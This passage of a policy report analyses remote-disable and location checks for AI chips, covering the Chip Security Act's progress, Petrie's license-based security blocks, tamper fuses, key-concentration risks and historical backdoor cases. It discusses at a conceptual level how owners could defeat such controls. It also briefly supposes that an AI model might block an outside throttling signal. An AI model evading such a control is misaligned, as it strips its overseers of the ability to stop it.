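Even a correct location may not show who is using a chip. The Center gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server, which could be part of Google's or Microsoft's cloud or could belong to a Chinese shell company training an AI model. A timing check would produce the same result in both cases. Commerce would have to identify the user through customer records and audits.

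None of these steps stops the chip. The Action Fund is right that a chip with this kind of check would keep working after someone moved it, unless the manufacturer also added geofencing.

### Industry's position

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) cites an MIT Technology Review interview in which Foster said Nvidia's representatives answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". The account rests on Foster's word, because the representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

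On November 30, Nvidia decided to require Fleet Intelligence at foreign neoclouds, which made it harder to defend the claim that tracking is infeasible. The decision does not prove that the tracking would still work if a smuggler tampered with it.

Trade associations have also argued that many data centers are "air-gapped", or cut off from outside networks, and so cannot respond to a distant server. This is a strong objection to a rule that every exported chip must verify its location online, but a much weaker one to the House text, which accepts audits instead. The associations want companies to validate the technology at global scale before any mandate. The Action Fund replies that they oppose deployment and then cite the lack of deployment as evidence against it. A limited trial that paid outside experts to try to cheat the verification would answer both sides better than an immediate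 mandate or several more years of study.

Companies that develop tracking software have the opposite commercial interest, since a mandate would bring them customers. The Action Fund points to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100, which suggest that existing chips can run a location check. However, a prototype run by cooperative users provides little evidence of how well the check would resist cheating.

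### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The act has not become law, but it is close. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated in May that the House committee's version would cost the government about $12 million through 2031. In July, supporters found a faster route than a separate vote. According to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item on the senator's website, the act and two other bills on chip exports were to go into a package of changes to the Senate's National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill.

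By November the Senate version included all three, as The Korea Times reported in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. The Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, was still promising to try to get the Senate's provisions into the final bill.

The three bills cleared their main obstacle on December 3, when Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include them in the final package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. House and Senate leaders had already agreed. Her unnamed sources said the bills had undergone "minimal changes" and that leaders might release the package within days. Both chambers still had to pass it, as Congress has done every year for half a century. The White House often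 asks for last-minute changes, and in 2025 Nvidia's lobbying, with White House backing, helped remove another chip measure, the Gain AI Act.

None of these reports gives the wording on remote-disable features that the negotiators chose. Eastland describes a requirement for "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which is closer to the House's choice of methods than to Cotton's insistence on location verification, but this is only a hint about the rest of the text. The two passages to look for in the final bill are the list of methods that Commerce must study and the opening words of any clause on kill switches. "The Secretary may not require" would prohibit Commerce from mandating them, while "may not be construed to direct" would leave the decision to Commerce and, if a chipmaker sued, to the courts.

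## How would a remote-disable feature work?

The most detailed design for remotely disabling an AI chip makes the chip stop working when its licenses run out. Thousands of small circuits are spread across the chip, and each one shuts down its own part unless it keeps receiving signed licenses. Nobody is known to have manufactured such a chip. A simpler version could run as firmware on some existing chips, but someone with physical access could defeat it more easily.

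### Why designers prefer a deadman's switch

A chip would check the signature on an off command the same way it checks one on a firmware update, but with the authorizer's public key. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) notes that heavy industry already uses emergency shutdown systems. At refineries and chemical plants, these systems halt a process when sensors detect hazardous conditions.

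Unlike a refinery's owner, a chip smuggler doesn't want the shutdown to work. The smuggler also controls every route to the chip, because a stop order has to pass through the smuggler's own network and host computer. Petrie (2025) chose a deadman's switch in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* for this reason. He argues that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are in unknown places, shielded from radio signals and disconnected from the internet.

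An owner can defeat an off command by blocking it, because the chip receives nothing whether a command was blocked or never sent, and it keeps running in both cases. With a deadman's switch, the chip needs new licenses to keep running, so if the owner cuts the connection, it receives none and eventually stops.

The drawback is that honest owners also need the connection. If the authorizer's servers fail for longer than a license lasts, their chips stop working, whereas chips with an off command would keep running. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup.

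The longer a license lasts, the longer a deadman's switch can take to stop a chip. An off command takes effect as soon as it arrives, but a chip with a deadman's switch can keep running until its current license runs out. If a regulator discovers a dangerous training run just after the chips have received three-day licenses, the run can continue for three days. An operator that wants an emergency stop for its own data center would therefore do better with an off command.

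### Inside a security block

Petrie calls each of the small circuits a *security block*. Each block controls a simple but necessary part of the chip's normal work, which he calls essential logic, such as a circuit that adds numbers or a switch that sends data left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. The block also keeps a count called the usage allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on, so the chip cannot do useful work until its first licenses arrive.

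To obtain a license, the block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce. The randomness comes from a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates whose timing varies slightly and unpredictably. A controller elsewhere on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks, and the owner forwards them to the authorizer. The design does not require anyone to trust this controller or the owner's computers, because the signature check fails if either alters a nonce or a license.

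If the authorizer approves, it signs a license for that nonce with its private key and returns it by the same route. The block checks the signature using ECDSA and a public key built into its circuit pattern. Petrie prefers this to writing the key into the chip after manufacture, when someone could enter the wrong key by accident or on purpose. This design also makes the key a hard-coded access point, because not even the manufacturer can replace it in a finished chip.

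When the signature is valid, the block adds a set number of operations to its allowance. It then subtracts one for every operation it performs and halts its essential logic when the allowance reaches zero. If a license adds *L* operations and the block performs *f* operations a second, a busy chip needs another license after *L*/*f* seconds. For example, a block that performs a billion operations a second needs an allowance of 43.2 trillion to work for half a day, which fits in a 46-bit counter.

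An idle chip keeps its allowance, because the allowance is measured in operations, not hours. If the chip loses power, however, it loses whatever allowance it had left. After a blackout, a data center would need new licenses for every block in every chip before it could resume work, perhaps while its internet connection was still down.

### Can an owner reuse an old license?

An old license is useless unless a block happens to generate the same nonce again. In a footnote, Petrie estimates the chance of this by assuming a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licenses per block per day for five years. The number of licenses is then

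1,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 × 5 × 365 = 3.65 trillion.

The footnote gives 36 trillion, which is about ten times too many for these inputs, although it would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip. The error does not affect his conclusion. A 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so the chance that a new one matches any of 3.65 trillion earlier ones is about 1 in 10²⁶, or about 1 in 10²⁵ with Petrie's total. Even if an owner could generate a billion nonces a second for a century, the chance that any of them would match one of the 3.65 trillion would be about 1 in 30 million.

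These odds depend on the nonces being truly random. If a faulty generator could produce only a million values, old licenses would soon start working again. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness. He also outlines a block that needs no randomness, because it builds each nonce from its serial number and a permanent count of the licenses it has used.

The footnote assumes a billion blocks that each need two licenses a day, so the authorizer would have to produce about 23,000 signatures a second. This constant use would make the authorizer's key harder to protect from theft than a firmware key, which a manufacturer can keep in a vault between occasional releases.

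The nonces may also worry owners who keep their data centers off the internet. Petrie estimates that a chip would have to send out about 10 kilobytes of them and acknowledges the concern that someone could use them to smuggle out data. At 16 bytes per nonce, 10,000 blocks would need 160 kilobytes. Random numbers look like encrypted data, so the owner could not tell by inspecting the nonces whether they contained stolen information. The owner would have to trust the block's design or pay experts to examine it.

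### Why use thousands of blocks?

If a chip had only one license check, an attacker could unlock the whole chip by disabling it. With thousands of blocks, each checking the license and controlling a different piece of essential logic, disabling one check frees only a small part of the chip. Petrie argues that this reverses the usual problem in computer security, where the defender has to stop every attack and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The attacker would have to get past the blocks one by one without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie aims to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, so he can tolerate a laboratory unlocking one chip at great expense.

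Even thousands of these blocks would take up little of the chip. A compact circuit for checking ECDSA signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie rounds the whole block up to 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. Petrie treats this as the share of the chip's area, which is only approximately right because some kinds of circuit pack more tightly than others. Designers would also have to fit the blocks in without slowing the circuits around them.

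Having many blocks makes the feature harder to defeat only if software cannot avoid them. Petrie says in one passage that an attacker would have to defeat every block, and in another that they would have to defeat most of them. The number depends on the chip's layout. If a program could run on parts of the chip that no block controls, the blocks elsewhere would not stop it. Petrie therefore wants auditors to confirm that every path for data and computation passes through several blocks.

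The main design also stores no secret on the chip. Each block needs only the public key, and someone who photographs the circuit and reads that key still cannot sign a license. Attestation is weaker in this respect because each chip holds a private key that its owner might extract. In the main design, the authorizer holds the private key that signs licenses, and if someone steals it, even thousands of blocks offer no protection.

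Identical blocks would also share any design mistake, so Petrie suggests mixing several types of block in each chip. Some could use other signature schemes, in case quantum computers eventually break ECDSA. Others could share a secret key with the authorizer, or hold thousands of secret bits and accept a license only if it contained the right values for a random selection of them. These last two types protect against a failure of public-key cryptography, but they put secrets back on the chip. Petrie would give each block different secrets, so that extracting one block's secrets would not unlock the rest.

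Having many blocks also creates a reliability problem. Suppose each block has a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life. With 10,000 blocks, about 1 percent of chips would have at least one failure. Manufacturers already design around defective circuits, but here they would have to do so without giving attackers a way to mark a working security block as defective.

### The firmware version

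A year earlier, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposed a simpler design, a license check that a manufacturer could add to existing chips through an update. Each license names one chip and has its own number and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under seven days.

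The firmware accepts a license only if it names the right chip, has a higher number than any license used before and carries the regulator's signature. The firmware then records the license as used, adds the licensed cycles to a meter and lets the chip run. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops and checks its memory for another license.

Owners can therefore collect several licenses in advance, which suits a data center without an internet connection. In the simplest case, the owner could email the regulator a list of chip serial numbers. But an owner could also stockpile licenses and keep running the chips long after the regulator had stopped issuing them. Stockpiling is much harder with the later security blocks, because each license has to match a nonce that the block has just generated.

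The firmware also needs a record of used licenses that the owner cannot erase. Petrie proposes recording them in unused one-time fuses, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of these. If it has 100 and burns one per license, each license has to last about 18 days for the chip to work for five years. Every restart would also waste what was left of the current license.

The main advantage of a firmware version is speed. In April 2024 Petrie estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and that manufacturers could deploy it within a year. A hardware version would take two to four years. Nvidia's documentation suggested that the H100 already had the most important features, including a signature check on firmware and rollback protection, which stops an owner from reinstalling older firmware that lacks the license check. Owners would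 still have to install the update, and Petrie suggested making installation a condition of the warranty or of future purchases.

The regulator's public key would be in the firmware, which the manufacturer signs. A later update could therefore replace a compromised key or correct a mistake, which is impossible when the key is part of the circuit. The manufacturer could also remove the restriction, as Nvidia accidentally did with its mining limiter.

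The firmware check is weaker against physical attack because it depends on a few components. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that disturbing the power supply can make an unprotected chip accept unsigned firmware. Petrie acknowledged the weakness but thought such attacks would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) supports firmware that deactivates chips in unauthorized places. It has the similarly modest goal of reducing the number of smuggled chips that work and does not promise perfect security.

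### Fuses that disable a chip permanently

A license check can also have a physical guard that destroys the chip if someone tries to reach the check's hardware. The guard is usually an enclosure with a fine conductive mesh in its walls. Cutting or drilling through the mesh changes its electrical properties, and a sensor inside detects the change and triggers the destruction. The guard is meant to stop the owner from removing a remote-disable feature. It is not one itself, because no outside party has to send a message to trigger it.

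In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the enclosure first erases the chip's secret keys. It can optionally also blow a large number of microscopic fuses, which makes the chip permanently unusable. *Technical Options* proposes antifuses. Unlike a fuse, an antifuse starts as a gap, which a high voltage permanently closes. Designers would scatter thousands or millions of antifuses across the chip and make the chip depend on their original pattern, so that changing the pattern would ruin the chip.

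Manufacturers would have to design the antifuses into new chips. For existing chips, *Technical Options* suggests placing capacitors beside the processor that store enough charge to destroy it with a voltage surge. It also mentions nanothermite, a reactive powder that would burn the chip's surface, but treats this as more experimental.

Erasing keys is less drastic, but it stops the chip only if the chip needs the erased key for something essential, such as decrypting its own firmware. *Technical Options* warns that even then, one employee who leaked the decrypted firmware could make it possible to re-enable every chip of that type.

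A tamper-detecting enclosure is difficult to build around an AI chip. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and any opening for air or cooling liquid is a possible way in. The enclosure's sensors also need a battery, because an attacker could otherwise unplug the chip before opening the case. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed affordable, practical tamper protection for advanced AI chips as an unsolved problem.

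False alarms would be expensive because nobody can undo a blown antifuse. If sensors wrongly detected tampering in one of every 1,000 chips each year, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose 100 a year. With licenses, an authorizer can correct a wrongful refusal by issuing another license.

### What exists so far

Several of the necessary parts are already in commercial products, but nobody has publicly combined them into a remote-disable feature for an AI chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) points to Intel On Demand, through which customers buy licenses to unlock extra functions on Intel processors. Some commercial security modules store cryptographic keys and erase them if someone tampers with the case.

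| Mechanism | Most advanced public version |
|---|---|
| Signature check on firmware | In AI chips on sale, including the H100 |
| License that unlocks processor functions | On sale as Intel On Demand |
| Erasing keys after tampering | On sale in security modules |
| Gate that runs only approved jobs | Working prototype on a reconfigurable chip |
| Circuits that slow an AI chip on demand | Simulation |
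| Firmware licenses for AI chips | Written design |
| Petrie's security blocks | Written design and a code repository |
| Fuses that destroy an AI chip after tampering | Written proposal |

The prototype gate is the closest of these to a working license check on an accelerator. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes the gate, which runs on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The gate sits between an ordinary processor and a small AI accelerator. A separate circuit board approves each job, encrypts it and gives it a sequence number. The gate releases a job only if the whole job passes the check and its number is higher than the last one accepted. In a test with a language model, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 that El-Hadedy had altered or resent. It added about ten microseconds to the start of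 each job.

These results suggest that an approval check can be fast and reliable, but El-Hadedy's design was meant to defend against faulty or hostile software. It assumes that nobody attacks the hardware physically, as an owner with laboratory tools could. It also keeps a secret key in the gate, which Petrie's main design avoids.

An expired license could also slow a chip instead of stopping it. Ansari describes a RAND proposal to cut the chip to 1 percent of its normal performance, so a day's work would take more than three months. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated more selective methods on a model of Nvidia's A100, an older accelerator. Cutting one of the chip's fast memories to an eighth of its size reduced performance by as much as 80 percent on calculations typical of reading a prompt, but barely affected those typical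 of writing the answer. Making the same memory eight times slower to respond had roughly the opposite effect. Ma and Forzani do not specify what would trigger the slowdown, and note that people or an AI model might try to block a signal from outside.

Ansari judged that hardware off-switches still needed research, meaning that as of April 2026 they were technically plausible but had no working prototype. Work on Petrie's design has continued, since Ma and Forzani cite a 2026 code repository by Petrie and Peter Drotos called "Security Block Architecture", but a repository is still far from a manufactured chip. Ansari also cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip controls, which would then take another 4 years to become widespread. If the companies had started in December 2026, the controls would be widespread between mid-2032 and the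 end of 2034.

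## Does one built-in control put every chip at risk at once?

One built-in control can put every chip at risk at once if a single key controls them all, but the risk depends on the design. If the chips have an off command, a thief with the key could shut down the whole fleet. If they have a deadman's switch, which stops chips that lack a signed license, the thief could run chips without permission. With this design, the fleet would stop only if the authorizer lost or destroyed its key, lost contact with the chips or refused to sign licenses.

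Critics usually focus on the worst case. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, for example, warns that attackers could make all American-made chips useless and shut down the systems that depend on them.

The phrase "single point of failure", which Nvidia uses against kill switches, has two meanings in this debate. Ansari applies it to designs in which one security processor secures one AI chip, so that whoever defeats the processor controls that chip. Petrie's thousands of security blocks address this problem but not the second one, which is that every block in every chip may trust the same authorizer.

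### From one key to every chip

The argument that one built-in control puts every chip at risk assumes that one key controls many chips, that someone could steal, lose or misuse that key, and that the damage would then reach all of those chips. Each assumption holds for only some designs.

In Petrie's main design, millions of chips could easily share a key. The key is part of the circuit pattern, which a factory prints from the same set of masks, or stencils, onto every chip of a given model. Quarterly estimates from Epoch AI, a research organization, add up to about 2.7 million H100s and H200s (a later version with more memory) for 2024 alone. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches. But in the main design, each new key requires at least one new mask, so a manufacturer would probably use only a few keys. In a location check, by contrast, each chip has its own key.

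The authorizer has to protect its key against both theft and destruction, and the precautions conflict. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places, but every backup gives a thief another target. If the yearly chance of a theft at any one site is *x*, the chance of at least one theft among *n* sites is 1 − (1 − *x*)ⁿ. With five sites and a 0.2 percent chance at each, that is about 1 percent. If each site also had an independent 0.2 percent chance of losing its copy, the chance of losing all five in the same year would be about 3 in 100 trillion. The real chance would be much higher, because one malicious administrator or one faulty command might erase every copy.

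An authorizer should keep few copies of an off-command key and many copies of the license key for a deadman's switch. Without the off-command key, it can no longer stop the chips, but they keep running. Losing the license key would eventually stop all the chips, so extra backups are worth some added risk of theft.

Even if nobody steals the key, the authorizer could misuse it. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disablement, because the feature would create a "single point of geopolitical leverage" that many states would refuse to accept. A government that buys American chips might worry more about misuse by the US government than about hackers.

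A forged off command also has to reach the chips. An isolated data center would never receive it, and a well-defended one might block it. But if regulators made owners keep a channel open for stop orders, an attacker could send the forged command through it. Isolation doesn't protect chips with a deadman's switch, which stop when no signal arrives.

They would stop at different times, though. Suppose each license lasts a busy chip three days and renewal times are evenly spread. If the authorizer's servers failed, about a third of the chips would stop on each of the next three days, so recovery within 24 hours would limit the interruption to about a third of the fleet.

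### Which failures stop the chips

| Failure | Off command | Deadman's switch | Location check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone copies a private key | The thief can stop every chip that receives a forged order | The thief can run chips without permission, and other chips keep running | The thief can fake one chip's location, and nothing stops |
| Every copy of the key is gone | Chips keep running, but nobody can stop them or restart any already stopped | Every chip stops when its allowance runs out | The affected chip cannot prove its location but keeps running |
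| Someone blocks the authorizer or the network | Chips keep running | Chips stop when their allowances run out | Checks fail, but chips keep running |
| The authorizer abuses its power | It can order chips to stop | It can refuse to sign licenses | It can track owners or falsely accuse them of smuggling |
| A site loses power and its network link together | Chips restart when power returns | Chips cannot restart without new licenses | Chips restart but cannot report |

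The table treats the location check as a pure reporting feature, not one that restricts the chip after a failed check.

A thief who copied a license key would defeat the regulator's control, but an honest owner might not notice any difference. It would be much worse if the thief also destroyed all the authorizer's copies, because only the thief could then keep the chips running and could charge owners for licenses.

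### When power and network fail together

Petrie's security blocks lose their allowance when the power goes off. If a data center loses both its electricity and its outside connection, it may therefore be unable to use its chips even after the electricity returns. Licenses that last for days help only chips that stay on, since a power cut of a few seconds would erase a three-day allowance.

Batteries and generators make this less likely, but a storm or earthquake can cut grid power for longer than a site's fuel lasts while also cutting cables and disabling local network equipment. A saboteur could cut both power and network connections on purpose. Other regions would keep working, so this would not stop every chip at once, but the affected region might need its computers most at that moment.

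Saved licenses would be useless, because each block needs one that matches its new nonce. If the operator had no satellite link, a courier would have to take the nonces out and bring new licenses back. If the blocks hold their nonces in memory that needs power, another blackout during the trip would make the new licenses useless too.

Petrie's alternative block, which counts licenses instead of generating random numbers, could solve this problem. Its next nonce is predictable, so the authorizer could sign an emergency license in advance and the owner could keep it in a safe. The owner could also use that license to run the chips for a few extra days after the authorizer withdrew permission. That risk seems acceptable if it lets a hospital restart its computers, though a regulator trying to stop a dangerous training run might disagree.

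### What a failure might cost

A simple formula can show which features of a design matter most:

expected yearly loss = chance of compromise in a year × chips affected × loss per chip.

Suppose one key controls a million chips and has a 1 percent chance each year of a compromise that stops them all, and an hour of a chip's time is worth $2. If the chips are down for 72 hours, their owners lose 72 × $2 = $144 per chip. If the compromise permanently disables the chips, the owners lose about $30,000 per chip, the price Epoch AI lists for Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for China. Epoch AI lists the H100 at $25,000.

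| | Chips down for 72 hours | Chips permanently disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per chip | $144 | $30,000 |
| Loss if it happens | $144 million | $30 billion |
| Expected loss per year | $1.44 million | $300 million |

The 1 percent and the $2 are assumptions, and there is no record of such attacks from which to estimate the chance. But the comparison between the columns doesn't depend on the 1 percent. Permanently disabling a chip costs about 208 times as much as stopping it for three days. For the expected losses to be equal, permanent disabling would have to happen about once in 21,000 years instead of once a century. No designer could credibly promise that it would be so rare, which is a strong argument against any feature that lets a remote order destroy a chip.

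A stoppage meant to be temporary can also become permanent. If someone destroys every copy of the private key that signs licenses, and the matching public key is built into the circuits, nobody can ever sign another valid license. The chips are as useless as if their fuses had blown, and the loss is closer to $30 billion than to $144 million. If someone instead steals the key that signs off commands, the authorizer could sign orders to restart the chips, but the thief could stop them again, and nobody could replace the public key inside. The 72-hour figure assumes that the authorizer can regain control, which is much more likely if a firmware update can replace the key.

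A million ruined chips could not be replaced quickly with money alone. At the 2024 production rate, making that many H100s and H200s would take about four and a half months, even if every other customer agreed to wait. A million H100s would also be about 5 percent of global AI computing power, which had reached the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

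The $2 price leaves out most of the harm to the people who depend on the chips. A hospital that loses its diagnostic software may have patients who cannot wait three days, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns of deaths where systems cannot shut down safely or switch to a backup. A rule limited to advanced data-center chips might not cover the GPU inside a medical scanner, but it could cover the cloud servers that a hospital uses to analyze the images. The formula also ignores that a hostile state would probably wait for a crisis to disable the chips, whereas an accident could happen on any day.

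The chance of compromise also depends on the number of chips. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, pointed out that common products attract more attacks because they are more rewarding targets. A key that controls ten million chips would be worth more to a thief than one that controls ten thousand, so doubling the number of chips could more than double the expected loss. The losses would also be concentrated. A large industry might manage a loss of $300 million every year, but here that average would come from one loss of $30 billion in 100 years. Using a separate key for each batch would reduce that largest loss even if the average stayed the same.

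### How concentrated AI chips already are

Epoch AI estimates that chips from one company, Nvidia, provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, with Google and Amazon accounting for much of the rest. Nvidia's position is weaker in China, where it sold 55 percent of AI accelerator cards in 2025 and Chinese companies sold 41 percent, according to figures from the research firm IDC in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*.

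Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google is the only one of the five that doesn't rely mainly on Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google owns about a quarter of all the computing power sold since 2022, and that about three quarters of its share comes from TPUs, the chips it designs itself. Epoch AI infers the number of Nvidia chips largely from Nvidia's revenue, which also includes some software and cloud services.

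A remote-disable feature would add to the weaknesses that Nvidia's chips already share. A serious mistake in the company's firmware or drivers, or the theft of its signing key, could already affect a large part of the world's AI hardware, much as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world in 2024.

A deadman's switch would still add a new risk. Chips usually keep working if their owner ignores Nvidia's updates for a month, but chips with a deadman's switch would stop working if their owner could not reach the authorizer for that long.

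A government-run authorizer could also expose chips from different companies to the same failure. Nvidia's signing key does not now control Google's TPUs. If the U.S. government required Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD to use one federal license key, a single failure could stop chips from all four companies. Letting each company run its own authorizer would keep these risks separate, but the government would have to trust the companies to withhold licenses when it asked.

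### The monoculture argument and its critics

Security experts debated a similar question about Microsoft Windows two decades ago. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) compared the world's computers to a monoculture, farmland planted with a single crop that one disease can wipe out. It cited an estimate that Windows had more than 97 percent of its market. Worms such as Nimda and Slammer spread quickly because each infected computer could attack others with the same flaws.

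Redundancy protects against random faults, because a spare is unlikely to break at the same moment as the original. Protecting against an attack that works equally well on the spare takes diversity, meaning equipment that doesn't share the same weakness. For example, a hospital that rents backup capacity from a second cloud provider gains nothing if both providers' chips have stopped because they lack licenses from the same authorizer.

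Other parts of the monoculture argument apply less well. In *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope* (2005), Geer calculated that an infection would probably get into a company with 5,000 computer users even if each user had only a 1 in 7,200 chance of letting it in, and he assumed it would then spread through the whole company. He also cited research by Sean Gorman, who found that the danger rose sharply once a single platform made up 43 percent of the computers communicating with one another. Nvidia's share is well above that, but Gorman's threshold concerned attacks that spread from machine to machine, and a chip that stops because its license has expired does not spread the failure to other chips.

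Geer and his colleagues treated vital, one-of-a-kind targets, such as air-traffic control computers, as a separate problem. They thought society could protect these targets by concentrating skilled people and money on them, but could not turn millions of ordinary users into security experts. An authorizer's key is a target of this kind. By their reasoning, its uniqueness is a reason to guard it extremely well, but does not by itself show that nobody should create it.

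Critics of the monoculture argument said that diversity costs too much. In Geer and Aucsmith's exchange *Monoculture* (2003), Dave Aucsmith observed that airlines standardize their fleets to save money, even though a design defect could then ground every plane. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), Schneier, a co-author of the 2003 report, found three flaws in its reasoning. Computers with the same software still have different firewalls, settings and updates, which is partly why the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Running several systems also requires more expertise, and one system secured by experts may be safer than two maintained by less skilled staff. Finally, he argued that two systems are little better than one, since biological diversity comes from hundreds or millions of variants.

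Schneier's point about differing surroundings offers little reassurance about a deadman's switch, because chips behind different firewalls still need the same authorizer's signature. His point about expertise is more relevant, because one well-funded authorizer might guard its key better than ten small ones would. If so, splitting the authority would make a failure more likely, but each failure would affect fewer chips.

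*Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports the conclusions of a workshop on the US Air Force's plan to standardize its desktop computers. The workshop found that whether diversity helps depends on the type of attack. Standardizing helps against attacks on badly configured machines, because experts can set up one configuration carefully. But it makes attacks that exploit programming or design errors more dangerous, because every machine has the same errors. Attacks that abuse misplaced trust between machines need a separate defense.

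O'Gara and colleagues propose varying the designs of AI chips, for example by building key parts from reconfigurable circuits, so that an attacker who defeated one design could attack only a fraction of the chips. This is a good defense against a design error in the license check. It would not help if someone stole the key used to sign shutdown commands, because every version of the circuit would accept a command signed with that key and stop.

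## What has happened in other products with built-in access or remote shutdown?

Intruders have abused built-in access or remote management in several products, mostly by taking over the systems around the feature instead of breaking its cryptography. In other cases, a flaw in the Clipper chip helped users escape surveillance, a remote lock apparently worked against thieves in Ukraine, and an accident caused the largest shutdown. None of the eight cases below involved an AI chip, and some are much closer analogies than others.

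| Case | Feature | Intended controller | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip, 1994 | Access to encrypted calls | Two US government agencies | A researcher showed that users could escape it |
| Juniper firewalls, 2012–15 | Random number generator with a possible master key | Unclear | Someone substituted their own key |
| Vodafone Greece, 2004–05 | Wiretap function | Phone company, under court order | Intruders tapped about 100 phones |
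| US phone companies, 2024 | Wiretap systems | Phone companies, under court order | Hackers copied information covered by court orders |
| Viasat modems, 2022 | Remote management | Network operator | Attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems |
| Melitopol farm machines, 2022 | Remote lock | Dealer or manufacturer | The lock reportedly stopped stolen machines |
| Newag trains, reported in 2023 | Hidden locks | Disputed | Trains would not start after independent repairs |
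| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Automatic updates | CrowdStrike | A faulty file crashed 8.5 million computers |

### Clipper's flaw helped users, not eavesdroppers

In 1993, the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which was supposed to encrypt telephone calls but let investigators with a wiretap order decrypt them. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies would each hold a share of it that was useless alone. At the start of a call, the chip encrypted the call's temporary key with its own secret key and sent the result, along with its serial number, in a 128-bit access field. An investigator who had recorded the call could read the serial number, obtain both shares of that chip's key, and use them to recover the temporary key.

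In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) describes how he found a way around this while working as a researcher at AT&T. The National Security Agency (NSA) had given him a card containing a related chip and agreed that he could publish his results. The receiving chip decrypted data only after checking the access field, but it did not have the sender's secret key, so it could not verify that the field contained the right temporary key. It could only verify a 16-bit checksum, a short number computed partly from the temporary key.

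A user could therefore try random fields until one passed. The checksum was 16 bits long, so this took about 2¹⁶ = 65,536 attempts. The other phone would accept the false field and the call would be as well encrypted as before, but investigators could not recover the key from the field. smb's *Matt Blaze's Clipper attack* (1994), a summary posted online with Blaze's permission, also mentions a group of attacks that worked only if both people used modified devices.

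The government played down the discovery. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, which the federal standards agency released in June 1994, quoted Blaze's estimate that the search took 28 minutes, far too long to wait for a phone call. The delay would matter less for email, one of the intended uses of the card Blaze tested. NIST also pointed out that a criminal could more easily encrypt the call with a second device, which is true but is not an argument for the chip.

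The statement also quoted Blaze as writing that none of his methods let an attacker read encrypted traffic. Nvidia omits this when it describes Clipper, and says researchers found flaws that could let "malicious parties" tamper with the software. But Clipper was hardware, and the people who could exploit Blaze's discovery were its users. Nvidia's complaint that Clipper created a centralized weakness is better supported. Blaze considered the growing database of users' keys a very attractive target for eavesdroppers, although he does not report that anyone broke into it.

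Clipper was never used widely enough to test that danger. AT&T was the only company to build a full product around it, a telephone attachment that cost more than $1,000. The government had to promise to buy a significant number. Blaze thinks the plan would have failed even without his paper, because software was making encryption almost free while Clipper required a special chip.

Of the eight cases, Clipper is built most like a license check on an AI chip. Both are fixed in hardware, depend on keys that an outside authority holds, and have to resist the device owner's attempts to bypass them. Petrie's license design avoids Clipper's particular mistake, because nobody can find a valid ECDSA signature in 65,536 guesses, but a similar mistake in the circuits would still be permanent. The economic lesson is less relevant to AI chips, because people who disliked Clipper could use cheap software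 instead, while no software can replace an AI accelerator.

### Juniper's altered constant

In December 2015, Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced that it had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. These firewalls also encrypted traffic between a company's offices. In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (2018), a shorter version of a 2016 paper, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues worked out what the code did by comparing dozens of ScreenOS versions.

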